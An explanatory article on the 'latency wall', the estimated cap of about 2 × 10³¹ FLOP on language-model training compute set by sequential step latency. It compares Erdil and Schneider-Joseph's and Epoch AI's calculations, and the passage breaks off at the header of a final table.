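# The latency wall: how the minimum time per training step limits AI training compute

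## Why can't training steps all run at the same time?

The latency wall is an estimated upper limit on the amount of arithmetic that anyone can spend on training a large language model in a fixed period, however many chips they use. The limit exists because training has to happen in order. Developers train a model through a long series of small corrections, each of which depends on the one before, and within each correction the data must pass through the model's layers one after another. Each stage takes some minimum time. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, estimated that these delays cap a three-month run at about 2 × 10³¹ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual additions and multiplications.

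For most of the past decade, developers could ignore this limit because they could train larger models by adding chips. *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of the same research from Epoch AI, where Erdil worked, reports that the first Transformer (the 2017 design behind today's language models) took 8 chips and 12 hours to train. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, took about 16,000 chips and two months. Developers rarely let a run go beyond six months, since the hardware and methods go out of date. Growth therefore has to come mainly from more and better chips working at once, which depends on which parts of training can happen at the same time.

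### The two chains

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and learns by predicting the next token. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Falcon-180B, an openly released model from 2023, has 180 billion parameters. It is a convenient example because its developers published the layout of its training run in detail.

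Each training step has three parts. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of tokens through the model and measure how far its predictions are from the actual text. This error is called the loss. In the backward pass, the chips compute the gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. The update then shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. According to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), Falcon-180B trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, in batches of 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or about 4.2 million tokens per batch. That implies about 830,000 steps, though the true number is somewhat higher because the team used smaller batches at the start.

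Each training step has to wait for the previous one because it uses the slope of the loss at the parameter values the previous step produced. For example, a model with a single parameter w and a loss of (w − 3)² does best at w = 3. If training starts at w = 0, the slope is −6. With a learning rate of 0.4 (the number that multiplies the slope to set the size of the move), the first step moves w to 2.4. The slope there is −1.2, so the second step moves w by 0.48, to 2.88. If two machines computed these steps at the same time, both would start from w = 0 and find a slope of −6. Their combined moves would carry w to 4.8, which is farther from 3 than the first step alone would leave it. The second machine needed the slope at 2.4, which couldn't be computed until the first step had finished. In a real model, the slope for each parameter depends on billions of other parameters, which the previous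 step also changed.

Each training step also contains a chain of computations that must run in order. A model consists of layers, and the number of layers is its depth (80 in Falcon-180B). For each token, a layer takes in a list of numbers (14,848 in Falcon-180B), multiplies it by matrices of weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer, which cannot start until it arrives. The non-linear function makes this order unavoidable. Without it, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph point out, all the layers of a dense model could be reduced to one matrix. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse, since the gradients in layer 79 depend on those from layer 80.

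Each step contains 80 layer computations in the forward pass and 80 in the backward pass, and the run has about 830,000 steps. More than 130 million layer computations must therefore happen one after another.

### Amdahl's law

Computer designers ran into the general form of this problem long ago. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in production runs did data-management housekeeping, which seemed to be sequential. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. He concluded that housekeeping alone would limit a parallel computer to five to seven times the speed of a sequential one.

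His paper contains no equations, but later writers put the argument into a formula. If a share s of a job must run in sequence and N processors can split the rest evenly, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one chip, and 5 of those hours are sequential work that can't be split across chips. Twenty chips finish in 5 + 95/20 = 9.75 hours, about ten times faster. A thousand chips take about 5.1 hours, and a million take just over 5. The speed-up never reaches 20, no matter how many chips are added.

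The usual reply to Amdahl, that people with more processors take on bigger problems in which the sequential share is smaller, is only half right for language models. Justin Rattner of Intel made this reply in a note to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper. A wider model, with longer lists of numbers per token, puts more arithmetic into each link without adding links. But developers also make larger models deeper and train them on more tokens, which lengthens both chains. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's rule is that parallel training can run into a bottleneck when total compute grows faster than the product of the batch size and the two dimensions of the weight matrices, because that product measures the work that chips can share.

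### Four ways of dividing a step

Chips can divide much of the work within a single training step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph distinguish four ways to do this and argue that the list is complete. Chips can share one matrix multiplication by splitting either the tokens or the weight matrix, or they can do different multiplications, which belong either to different layers or to different "experts" within a layer.

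| Method | What it splits | When chips must communicate | Falcon-180B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch | Once per step, before the update | 64 ways |
| Tensor parallelism | The weight matrices inside a layer | After every one or two matrix multiplications | 8 ways |
| Pipeline parallelism | The stack of layers | Whenever tokens pass from one group of layers to the next | 8 ways |
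| Expert parallelism | The experts inside a layer | In every layer | Not used |

The numbers multiply: 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that Falcon's developers used).

The Falcon team used data parallelism, running 64 copies of the model on 32 of the 2,048 sequences each. If each copy had updated its weights using only the gradients from its own sequences, the copies' weights would have diverged. They first had to add up their gradients through an all-reduce, in which a group of chips sum their partial results and each chip receives the total. For example, if four chips hold 1, 2, 3 and 4, they all hold 10 afterwards. Three messages can gather the total on one chip, and three more can send it to the others. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that N chips need at least 2(N − 1) messages when each message carries one partial sum.

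One copy of Falcon-180B did not fit on one chip, because its weights, gradients and optimizer state took about 765 gigabytes and each GPU had 40 gigabytes of memory. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices across chips. Every number in the product of two matrices is a long sum, so eight chips can each compute an eighth of the terms, but none has a usable answer until an all-reduce adds up their partial sums. This happens in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes. The Falcon team ran the two parts of each layer side by side, which cut the all-reduces per layer from two to one. They also kept tensor parallelism inside a node, a single machine with eight GPUs and a fast internal connection called NVLink.

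Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips its own consecutive layers. Dividing Falcon-180B's 80 layers evenly among 8 groups, for example, would give each group ten. Sending the whole batch through at once would leave seven of the eight groups idle at any moment, so developers cut the batch into m microbatches and send them through one after another. On a simple schedule with P groups, the idle share is (P − 1)/(P − 1 + m), which for 8 groups and 32 microbatches is 7/39, or 18%. Newer schedules can remove the idle time altogether. All these schedules work by giving idle chips other tokens to process, but each token still has to pass through all 80 layers in order.

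Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains several sets of weights, called experts, and a small router picks one or a few of them for each token. Different chips hold different experts, so in every layer the chips must send each token to its chosen experts and, if several experts handle the same token, combine their outputs. Falcon-180B is a dense model, meaning that every token uses all the weights, so it has no experts to distribute.

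Developers combine the methods because each one has to move more data between chips as its own degree rises, while the number of chips is the product of all the degrees. As Epoch AI explains, raising the degrees together requires moving the least data for a given number of chips. But all four methods divide the work within a step, so none of them lets a step begin before the previous one has ended.

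### Latency, bandwidth and utilisation

The time a message between chips takes depends on latency and bandwidth. Latency is the delay before a message (or a computation) completes, however small it is. Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection can move per second. Each GPU in the Falcon-180B cluster had a network connection of 50 gigabits, or 6.25 gigabytes, per second. Suppose its latency was one microsecond, a millionth of a second. A 6.25-gigabyte message then takes about a second, and the latency is negligible. A 625-byte message takes 1.1 microseconds, of which only 0.1 is spent moving the data. Quadrupling the bandwidth would cut the large message's time to about a quarter of a second, but the small one's only to 1.025 microseconds.

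Whether bandwidth or latency matters more depends on the kind of traffic. The Falcon team found that bandwidth had only a limited effect on overall training speed, while the latency of Amazon's cloud network was the main bottleneck for pipeline messages, especially with small models. Latency has so far added little to the training time of large models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that an all-reduce across the eight GPUs of a node takes roughly 10 microseconds, while one of Falcon-180B's matrix multiplications takes about a millisecond, roughly a hundred times as long.

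Buying more chips and cables adds bandwidth to a cluster, which speeds up a run limited by bandwidth, though less than proportionally. It does not speed up a run limited by latency. Engineers track the waste through utilisation, the share of a chip's arithmetic capacity that a training run uses. Once latency is the limit, doubling the number of chips halves their utilisation and does not make the run finish sooner.

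### How much compute, and how many tokens

How many steps a run needs depends on how many tokens it must process, and that depends on the size of the model. Two rules connect these quantities. The first gives the training compute:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the factor of six by counting operations. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes four, twice as many, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one to compute the gradients for the weights and one to compute the gradients that the layer below needs. The formula omits attention scoring, the work of comparing tokens with one another, which *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) puts at 6 × width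 × layers × sequence length per token. For Falcon-180B this adds only about 1.4%, but it would add more with much longer sequences.

The second is the Chinchilla rule: a dense model makes best use of compute when its developers train it on about 20 tokens per parameter. It comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models of between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and looked for the split between model size and tokens that gave the lowest loss on a fixed budget. They fitted the loss with the formula

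loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, E a floor that no model can beat, and A, B, α and β constants. A bigger model shrinks the second term and more tokens shrink the third. On a fixed budget, more of one means less of the other. If α and β are equal, which is roughly what the data show, the best split always has D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), a constant. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the values that produce the familiar ratio: with α near 0.35 and B about 2.85 times A, the result is 20.

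Chinchilla, the model the rule is named after, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, exactly 20 per parameter. Its training compute was therefore 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Gopher, an earlier model from the same developers, used about the same amount of compute, with four times as many parameters and about a quarter of the tokens. Chinchilla outperformed it on a wide range of tests.

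The Chinchilla rule matters for the chain of steps because it calls for far more tokens than earlier advice did. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times the tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule, both grow by about 3.2 times. Many developers now deliberately train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. The 20-to-1 ratio minimises only the training loss for a given amount of training compute, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, and a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. At the same training compute, such a model needs even more steps unless its batches also grow.

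The number of steps is the number of tokens divided by the batch size, so larger batches reduce the number of steps that must run in sequence. Doubling the batch size nearly halves the number of steps a model needs, up to the critical batch size. Beyond that size, extra tokens per step bring sharply diminishing returns, because they mostly refine gradients that were already accurate enough.

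## How does a minimum step time become a cap on training compute?

A minimum time per training step limits the number of steps in a run of fixed length. Each step can usefully process only a limited batch, so the number of tokens the run can usefully process is also limited. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph turn this into a limit on compute by adding the Chinchilla rule, which ties the number of tokens to the size of the model.

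### The shortest possible step

The calculation starts from the latency floor, the shortest possible time for one matrix multiplication and the communication that follows it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set it at 9 microseconds. Half is the minimum time they measured for a multiplication on an Nvidia A100 GPU, however small the matrices, and the other half is their allowance for the network.

They then count how many multiplications must happen one after another, using a simplified model in which each layer has two weight matrices. The first turns a token's list of numbers into a longer list, and the second turns that back into a list of the original length. A real Transformer layer also contains attention, which has its own weight matrices, but chips can process those at the same time as the other two, as they did for Falcon-180B. Leaving attention out therefore gives the shortest chain of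 multiplications that a Transformer could have.

The forward pass adds two multiplications per layer to the chain. The backward pass contains four, but only the two that produce gradients for the layer below hold anything up. Chips can compute the gradients for the layer's own weights later, when they would otherwise be idle. The chain therefore has four multiplications per layer, and

shortest step = 4 × L × t_L,

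where L is the number of layers and t_L is the latency floor.

### A worked example

Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with N parameters trains on 20N tokens. With B tokens in each batch, that takes 20N/B steps. The largest model that fits into a run of length t is the one whose steps, each at its shortest, fill the whole run:

(20N/B) × 4 × L × t_L = t, which gives N = tB / (80 × L × t_L).

Epoch AI works this out for a three-month run with 120 layers, a latency floor of 9 microseconds and a batch of 4 million tokens, about the size that developers used for both Falcon-180B and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. In steps:

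1. The shortest step takes 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or about 4.3 milliseconds.
2. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, so about 1.8 billion steps fit.
3. At 4 million tokens per step, the run can process about 7.3 × 10¹⁵ tokens, or 7.3 quadrillion.
4. Dividing by 20 gives about 3.7 × 10¹⁴ parameters, or 370 trillion, which Epoch AI rounds to 400 trillion.
5. Training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, or about 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP, which rounds to 2 × 10³¹.

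A training run at the latency wall would take more than 2,000 times as many steps as Falcon-180B's did, on a model with about 2,000 times as many parameters.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's own calculation uses 100 layers instead of 120. The shortest step is then 3.6 milliseconds, so the run can fit about 2.2 billion steps and process 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens. That allows a model with 440 trillion parameters and about 2.3 × 10³¹ FLOP of training compute, so both calculations round to the same headline figure.

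The model's size is also why the calculation adds a network delay to every multiplication. Giving each chip a complete copy of the model would avoid most of that delay, but even at one byte per parameter, 370 trillion parameters would fill more than 9,000 of the Falcon team's 40-gigabyte GPUs. With the weights spread over that many chips, some result has to cross the network at nearly every layer.

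### First a cap on tokens

The number of parameters played no part in the first three steps of the example. Latency limits only how many tokens a run can process:

tokens ≤ tB / (4 × L × t_L).

This limit does not depend on the model's width if depth and batch size stay the same. A wider model does more arithmetic per token, but chips can share that arithmetic without lengthening the chain. With enough chips, a run could in principle perform any amount of arithmetic on its 7.3 quadrillion tokens.

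The cap on tokens becomes a cap on compute only when something fixes how many parameters go with them. If a developer uses r tokens per parameter, then

training compute = 6 × tokens² / r.

With r at 20 tokens per parameter, the token cap in the example limits training to 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP. A developer who trains on 200 tokens per parameter reaches the same cap at a tenth of that compute, 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A model the size of Falcon-180B would reach its cap with even less compute. With 80 layers, it could train on about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ tokens in three months, roughly 3,000 times what Falcon-180B trained on, but because it has only 180 billion parameters, the run would use about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

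A developer can exceed 2 × 10³¹ FLOP by undertraining, which means using fewer than 20 tokens per parameter. Epoch AI acknowledges this option but considers it implausible, because the Chinchilla results imply that undertraining yields less capability per unit of compute.

The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much less. If both its exponents are 0.35, the parameter term and the token term are equal in a model that follows the Chinchilla rule. Suppose a developer at the wall uses ten times as many parameters and no more tokens. The parameter term falls by 55% and the token term doesn't change, so the part of the loss that training can remove falls by 28%. The same tenfold increase in compute would have cut it by 33% if the developer could also have added tokens. On these numbers, the penalty for moderate undertraining is small.

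That result depends on putting all the extra parameters into width. In the models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, depth grew roughly as the 0.27 power of the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger would have nearly twice as many layers. Each step would take nearly twice as long, and the run could process only about half as many tokens. The loss would then fall by about 16%, no more than it would with two or three times the compute and no wall. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* similarly found only small reductions in loss from undertraining under a latency limit, assuming the same growth in depth. All of these numbers are rough because they come from extrapolating a formula fitted to models of at most 16 billion parameters.

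Mixture-of-experts models change the conversion too, because each token uses only some of the weights. If a model has E experts per layer and each token visits one of them, the arithmetic per token falls by a factor of E. If the developer still used 20 tokens for every parameter in the whole model, eight experts would lower the cap from 1.6 × 10³¹ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that such models can also use larger batches, with batch size growing as the square root of E. Because the cap depends on the square of the batch size, this would bring it back to its value for a dense model. They say nobody has established how much sparsity allows batches to grow.

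A cap of 7 quadrillion tokens matters only if developers can find that many. Epoch AI estimated that between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens would be available for training by 2030. The estimate includes text, images, video and audio, counts a token again each time a run reuses it, and excludes model-generated data. The cap falls in the upper part of that range, so a developer limited to human-made data could run short of tokens before time, although synthetic data might remove that limit.

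### Why the wall gets closer as models grow

Latency hardly matters for a small model because the run has time to spare. The table shows a series of models that follow the Chinchilla rule, each trained for three months with batches of 4 million tokens.

| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Steps | Time available per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 billion | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 900,000 | 8.8 seconds |
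| 1.8 trillion | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 9 million | 0.88 seconds |
| 18 trillion | 3.9 × 10²⁸ | 90 million | 88 milliseconds |
| 180 trillion | 3.9 × 10³⁰ | 900 million | 8.8 milliseconds |
| 370 trillion | 1.6 × 10³¹ | 1.8 billion | 4.3 milliseconds |

A model with ten times the parameters needs ten times the tokens and so ten times the steps. Each step must take a tenth of the time for the run to fit in the same three months. A 120-layer model needs at least 4.3 milliseconds per step, so the series cannot extend past the last row. In the first row, a step could take 2,000 times as long as that minimum and the run would still finish on schedule.

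Training compute rises a hundredfold each time the time per step falls tenfold, so compute can still grow a great deal before it reaches the latency wall. In 2024, when frontier training compute was growing about 4.2 times a year, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected it to reach the wall in about seven years.

The table keeps batch size and depth constant, but developers usually increase both as they build larger models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect the critical batch size to grow roughly as the cube root of the number of parameters, and they take the growth of depth from the Hoffmann models. Between the first and last rows of the table, these trends would multiply the batch size by about 13 and the number of layers by about 8. The cap depends on batch size divided by depth, so the two effects mostly cancel. They therefore keep both constant in their main derivation, though they describe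 the evidence for the cancellation as weak.

### Why compute depends on the square of each input

Substituting the formula for N into the formula for training compute gives the general form of the wall:

maximum compute = (3/160) × ((B × t) / (L × t_L))² FLOP.

The square appears because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, and the Chinchilla rule makes the two rise together. If a run can process twice as many tokens, the developer can train a model twice as large on them, which takes four times the compute. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects the cap of 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP in the 120-layer example.

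| Input | Value in the example | Cap if the input doubles (FLOP) | Cap if the input halves (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size (B) | 4 million tokens | 6.4 × 10³¹ | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| Run length (t) | 3 months | 6.4 × 10³¹ | 4 × 10³⁰ |
| Layers (L) | 120 | 4 × 10³⁰ | 6.4 × 10³¹ |
| Latency floor (t_L) | 9 microseconds | 4 × 10³⁰ | 6.4 × 10³¹ |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 8 × 10³⁰ | 3.2 × 10³¹ |

The last row differs from the others because changing the tokens per parameter changes the size of the model but not the token cap.

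Run length is the only input that developers can simply choose, within limits. Epoch AI found that the time developers spend training frontier language models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It argued that runs longer than about nine months do not make economic sense, and projected that frontier runs would reach that length around 2027. A nine-month run is three times as long as the run in the example, so its cap is nine times as high, at about 1.4 × 10³² FLOP. Any further increase in the cap would then have to come from the other inputs.

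The exponent of 2 in the formula is exact only if batch size and depth stay fixed as the cap changes. A developer who could train a larger model would probably add layers, which uses up some of the gain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow for this by letting batch size and depth each grow as a power of training compute. If α is the power for batch size minus the power for depth, the exponent becomes 2/(1 − 2α). If only depth grows, at the rate in the Hoffmann models, α is about −0.135, the exponent is about 1.6, and doubling the run length triples the cap instead of quadrupling it. If batch size also grows, at the rate they expect, α is about 0.03 and doubling the run length multiplies the cap by about 4.4. The exponent rises quickly when batch size grows much faster than depth. At α = 0.2 it is 3.3, and doubling the run length multiplies the cap by ten.

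Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their latency calculations are accurate only to within a factor of 10 to 100, because errors in the inputs are squared. Batch size, depth and the latency floor are all estimates of what future developers will manage. If each were off by a factor of two and all three errors pushed the cap the same way, the cap would be off by a factor of 2⁶, or 64. Errors that pushed it in different directions would partly cancel. Other published estimates, which use different inputs, also differ from 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Using 120 layers instead of 100 changes the cap by a factor of only 1.4, which is negligible next to this uncertainty.

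### Why more chips do not help

The number of chips does not appear in the formula. Adding chips speeds up a step by giving each chip a smaller piece of every matrix multiplication, but only until the pieces are so small that the latency floor determines the step time.

Falcon-180B was far from that point. Its multiplications took about a millisecond each on 4,096 GPUs. Spreading the same work over 100 times as many GPUs, about 410,000, would in the best case cut the arithmetic in each multiplication to 10 microseconds, close to the floor. On about 4 million GPUs, the arithmetic would take only 1 microsecond, but the multiplication, including communication, would still take 9 microseconds.

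A shortage of bandwidth has a milder effect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that when bandwidth is the limit, utilisation typically falls with the cube root or the fourth root of the number of chips. Ten times as many chips would then do about five times as much useful work, whereas under a latency limit they would do no extra work.

Latency leaves chips idle well before training reaches the wall. The 4 × L × t_L minimum assumes that the whole batch moves through the model at once, which leaves most of the chips in a pipeline idle. With one layer per group of chips, the most efficient schedule that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider needs about two microbatches per layer to keep the chips busy, and each group performs six multiplications per microbatch. A step then takes at least 12 × L × t_L, three times the minimum. Only a third as many steps fit into the run, so the largest model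 is a third of the size and its training uses a ninth of the compute. For the 100-layer case, the limit for an efficient run is then about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, even with unlimited bandwidth. With the bandwidth of real hardware, utilisation starts to fall much earlier, at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Developers could instead use extra chips to process more tokens in each step, but tokens beyond the critical batch size add little. They could also train a wider model on the same tokens, but that is undertraining, which has the diminishing gains described above.

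Few developers will be able to test this limit soon. Performing 1.6 × 10³¹ FLOP in three months requires about 2 × 10²⁴ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a GPU released in 2022, can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision. A run at this limit would need about a billion H100s working at full speed, and several times more at the utilisation that latency would allow.

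## Why do published estimates of the wall differ?

Central estimates of the latency wall range from about 7 × 10³⁰ to 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. They differ mainly in their assumptions about how long the training run lasts and how much the network slows each matrix multiplication. They also assume very different batch sizes and depths, but those differences largely cancel.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's estimate of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP lies between two that Epoch AI published in August 2024 in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*. Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030, when a run on that trend would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It considered electrical power, chip production, data and latency as possible obstacles. Power and chip production were the tightest constraints and latency was a distant concern, so a rough estimate of the wall was enough for its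 purpose.

### Epoch AI's calculation

Epoch AI also combined a shortest possible step with the Chinchilla rule, but it chose different inputs:

1. Each matrix multiplication takes at least 13.7 microseconds. The multiplication itself takes 4.5, the minimum that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured, and an all-reduce between GPUs in the same node takes 9.2. Epoch AI worked out the all-reduce time from constants in NCCL, Nvidia's software library for communication between GPUs.
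2. Each layer needs four multiplications in a row. One prepares the inputs for attention, one computes the attention, and the other two are the pair that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph include in their simplified layer. Going forward and backward makes eight, or about 110 microseconds per layer, which Epoch AI rounded up to 120.
3. The number of layers is 0.088 × N^0.27, where N is the number of parameters. This is the trend that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted to the Hoffmann models.
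4. Each batch contains 60 million tokens, which is what people speculated that OpenAI had used for GPT-4, its 2023 model.
5. The run lasts nine months, the top of the range of two to nine months that Epoch AI considered.

The number of parameters now affects both the number of steps and the length of each step. The largest model is the one for which

(20N/B) × 0.088 × N^0.27 × t_layer = t,

where t_layer is the minimum time per layer. Solving for N gives

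N = (tB / (1.76 × t_layer))^(1/1.27).

With Epoch AI's inputs, N is about 700 trillion parameters. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model of this size trains on 14 quadrillion tokens and uses about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. It would have about 900 layers by the depth trend, or about 850 working backwards from the rounded 120 microseconds. The run would have about 230 million steps, each taking at least a tenth of a second.

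### Communication across nodes

Epoch AI's 13.7 microseconds applies only if the GPUs that share a multiplication are in the same node. Developers usually arrange them this way today, but a model with hundreds of trillions of parameters is too large for this arrangement, so Epoch AI also did the calculation for an all-reduce that crosses between nodes.

The delay then depends on how many nodes take part. In a standard network, switches connect the nodes in a tree. Partial sums travel up the tree and the totals travel back down, so the time for a multiplication and its all-reduce is

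7.4 + 2 × (0.6 × n + 5 × log₂ m) microseconds,

where n is the number of participating GPUs in each node and m is the number of nodes. Each doubling of the number of nodes adds 10 microseconds.

Epoch AI's example uses 300 million H100s. An H100 must process at least about 330 tokens at a time, or it spends too long waiting for its memory. Data and pipeline parallelism can therefore split a batch of 60 million tokens into at most about 180,000 pieces. To use all the GPUs, developers would also have to split the weight matrices into roughly 2,000 pieces. If they split along both rows and columns, each all-reduce involves about 45 GPUs (the square root of 2,000), spread over about 16 nodes. The formula then gives about 50 microseconds per multiplication, or 400 microseconds per layer, and the cap falls to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

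In this version, adding chips makes each step slower. A larger run needs more GPUs, which means more pieces, more nodes in each all-reduce and a longer delay per layer. Epoch AI therefore had to solve for cluster size and model size together.

The number of chips doesn't appear in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula because they assume an optimised network, such as a mesh with direct links between nodes, in which the delay doesn't grow with the number of participants. Epoch AI agrees that a mesh would avoid the growth, but says it would need more complicated wiring. Epoch AI's two figures therefore differ by nearly a factor of nine mostly because it is uncertain which networks engineers will build.

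Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's allowance for network latency is also optimistic by current standards. They cite about 10 microseconds for an all-reduce within one node but include only 4.5 in their latency floor. Including the full 10 would raise the floor to 14.5 microseconds and lower their cap from 2.3 × 10³¹ to about 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

### Why a larger batch and a deeper model cancel out

The table compares the three calculations. The layer counts and shortest steps in the Epoch AI columns, and the parameter count in the last column, follow from Epoch AI's published results and the depth trend.

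| | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph | Epoch AI, within a node | Epoch AI, across nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size (tokens) | 4 million | 60 million | 60 million |
| Layers | 100 | about 900 | about 670 |
| Multiplications per layer, both passes | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Time per multiplication, including communication | 9 microseconds | 13.7 microseconds | 50 microseconds |
| Shortest step | 3.6 milliseconds | about 0.1 seconds | about 0.27 seconds |
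| Run length | 3 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| Parameters | 440 trillion | 700 trillion | about 240 trillion |
| Cap (FLOP) | 2.3 × 10³¹ | 6 × 10³¹ | 7 × 10³⁰ |

Epoch AI puts the cap at 6 × 10³¹ FLOP, while Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put it at 2.3 × 10³¹. Epoch AI's batch is 15 times as large, which alone would multiply the cap by 225, because the cap depends on the square of the batch size. But its within-node model is also nine times as deep, which divides the cap by 81. Together, these differences raise the cap by a factor of about 2.8. Epoch AI's run is three times as long, but each layer also takes about three times as long, so those differences cancel almost exactly.

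The relevant quantity is the number of batch tokens per layer of the model. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 40,000, and Epoch AI's within-node calculation implies about 67,000. Falcon-180B, with 80 layers and a batch of 4.2 million tokens, had about 52,000, so both figures are close to what developers have done.

Combining the batch size from one calculation with the depth from the other gives misleading results. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula gives a cap of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 4 million tokens and 900 layers, but about 5 × 10³³ with 60 million tokens and 100 layers. Their inputs of 4 million tokens and 100 layers are a simplification that relies on batch size and depth growing together. If their growth trends held up to a dense model with 440 trillion parameters, that model would have about 790 layers and could use batches of about 87 million tokens, much closer to Epoch AI's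 figures.

The table also shows that the wall comes from the sum of many network delays within a training step, not from a single delay. At the wall, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's step contains 400 multiplications in a row, each with a 9-microsecond delay. Epoch AI's within-node step contains about 7,200. If Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's step could shrink to a single 9-microsecond delay, the run would fit 400 times as many steps and the cap would be 160,000 times as high, at about 4 × 10³⁶ FLOP.

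The rough agreement between the two sources is weak evidence that either is right, because they are not independent. Epoch AI took the time for one multiplication and the depth trend from Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's work, so an error in either would affect both estimates in the same direction. The depth trend is the more worrying input, because Epoch AI extends it from models of at most 16 billion parameters to one about 44,000 times as large.

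### Four operations per layer or eight?

Epoch AI's published equations do not fully match its main text. In the main text, it counts eight multiplications per layer, four in each direction. In Appendix E, which gives the equations behind the figure of 7 × 10³⁰, it multiplies the delay by four. It explains that the batch passes twice through each of a layer's two blocks, attention and feedforward. But by the main text's count, each block contains two multiplications.

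Eight multiplications take 400 microseconds per layer, and the formula for N then gives a cap of about 8 × 10³⁰ FLOP, close to the published 7 × 10³⁰. Four multiplications would take 200 microseconds and give a cap of more than 2 × 10³¹. The calculation therefore probably used eight, and the figure of four is probably a mistake in the write-up.

There are two smaller mismatches. The appendix version of the formula counts nodes at eight GPUs each, while the main text uses fewer than three. Using eight would cut the time per multiplication from 50 microseconds to about 36. The main text also uses a constant of 7.4 microseconds, but the two parts that Epoch AI lists in a note, 4.5 for the multiplication and 6.8 for communication, add up to 11.3. Using 11.3 would lower the cap by about a tenth.

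Whether the true count is four or eight depends on the model's design as well as the arithmetic. Falcon-180B runs attention in parallel with the rest of the layer, which shortens the chain. In Epoch AI's formula, halving the time per layer roughly triples the cap.

### The published ranges

Epoch AI gives 80% confidence intervals for the wall as well as single figures. The interval is 2 × 10³⁰ to 2 × 10³² FLOP with a batch of 60 million tokens, and 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² FLOP if batches can grow with the cube root of the number of parameters. Both intervals come from a simulation that draws the uncertain inputs from probability distributions.

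The ranges are harder to interpret than the single figures. Epoch AI says that letting batches grow would push the wall back by an order of magnitude, yet the middle of both ranges is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. The top of the first range is also higher than its stated inputs allow. Epoch AI ties that range to delays of at least 270 to 400 microseconds per layer, but even 270 microseconds over a nine-month run gives only about 1.5 × 10³¹ FLOP, so the simulation must include some longer runs or shallower models. The ranges mostly reflect Epoch AI's uncertainty about its inputs.

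Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that the cap could be much higher, reaching 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, if batch size could grow much faster than depth. They point out that a run of that size would use more energy than the world consumes in a year, so latency would no longer be the limiting factor.

### Later estimates

Epoch AI's later summary of Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's research, the source of the 120-layer example, is the closest thing to a revision of the August 2024 estimate. It drops the August inputs and returns to an estimate of 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

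Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report commissioned by Google DeepMind, lists latency as a possible bottleneck, along with investment, data, power and chip production. It concludes that none of them is clearly an obstacle to growth before 2030. The report has sections on investment, data, hardware and energy, but none on latency. It projects that the largest runs will use about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The low end of Epoch AI's lower range from 2024 is 20 times higher. If compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, runs would reach that level about two years later.

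### Shorter and longer runs

Much of the disagreement disappears when the estimates assume the same run length. This table shows each cap recalculated for three run lengths, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Run length | Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (FLOP) | Epoch AI, within a node (FLOP) | Epoch AI, across nodes (FLOP) |
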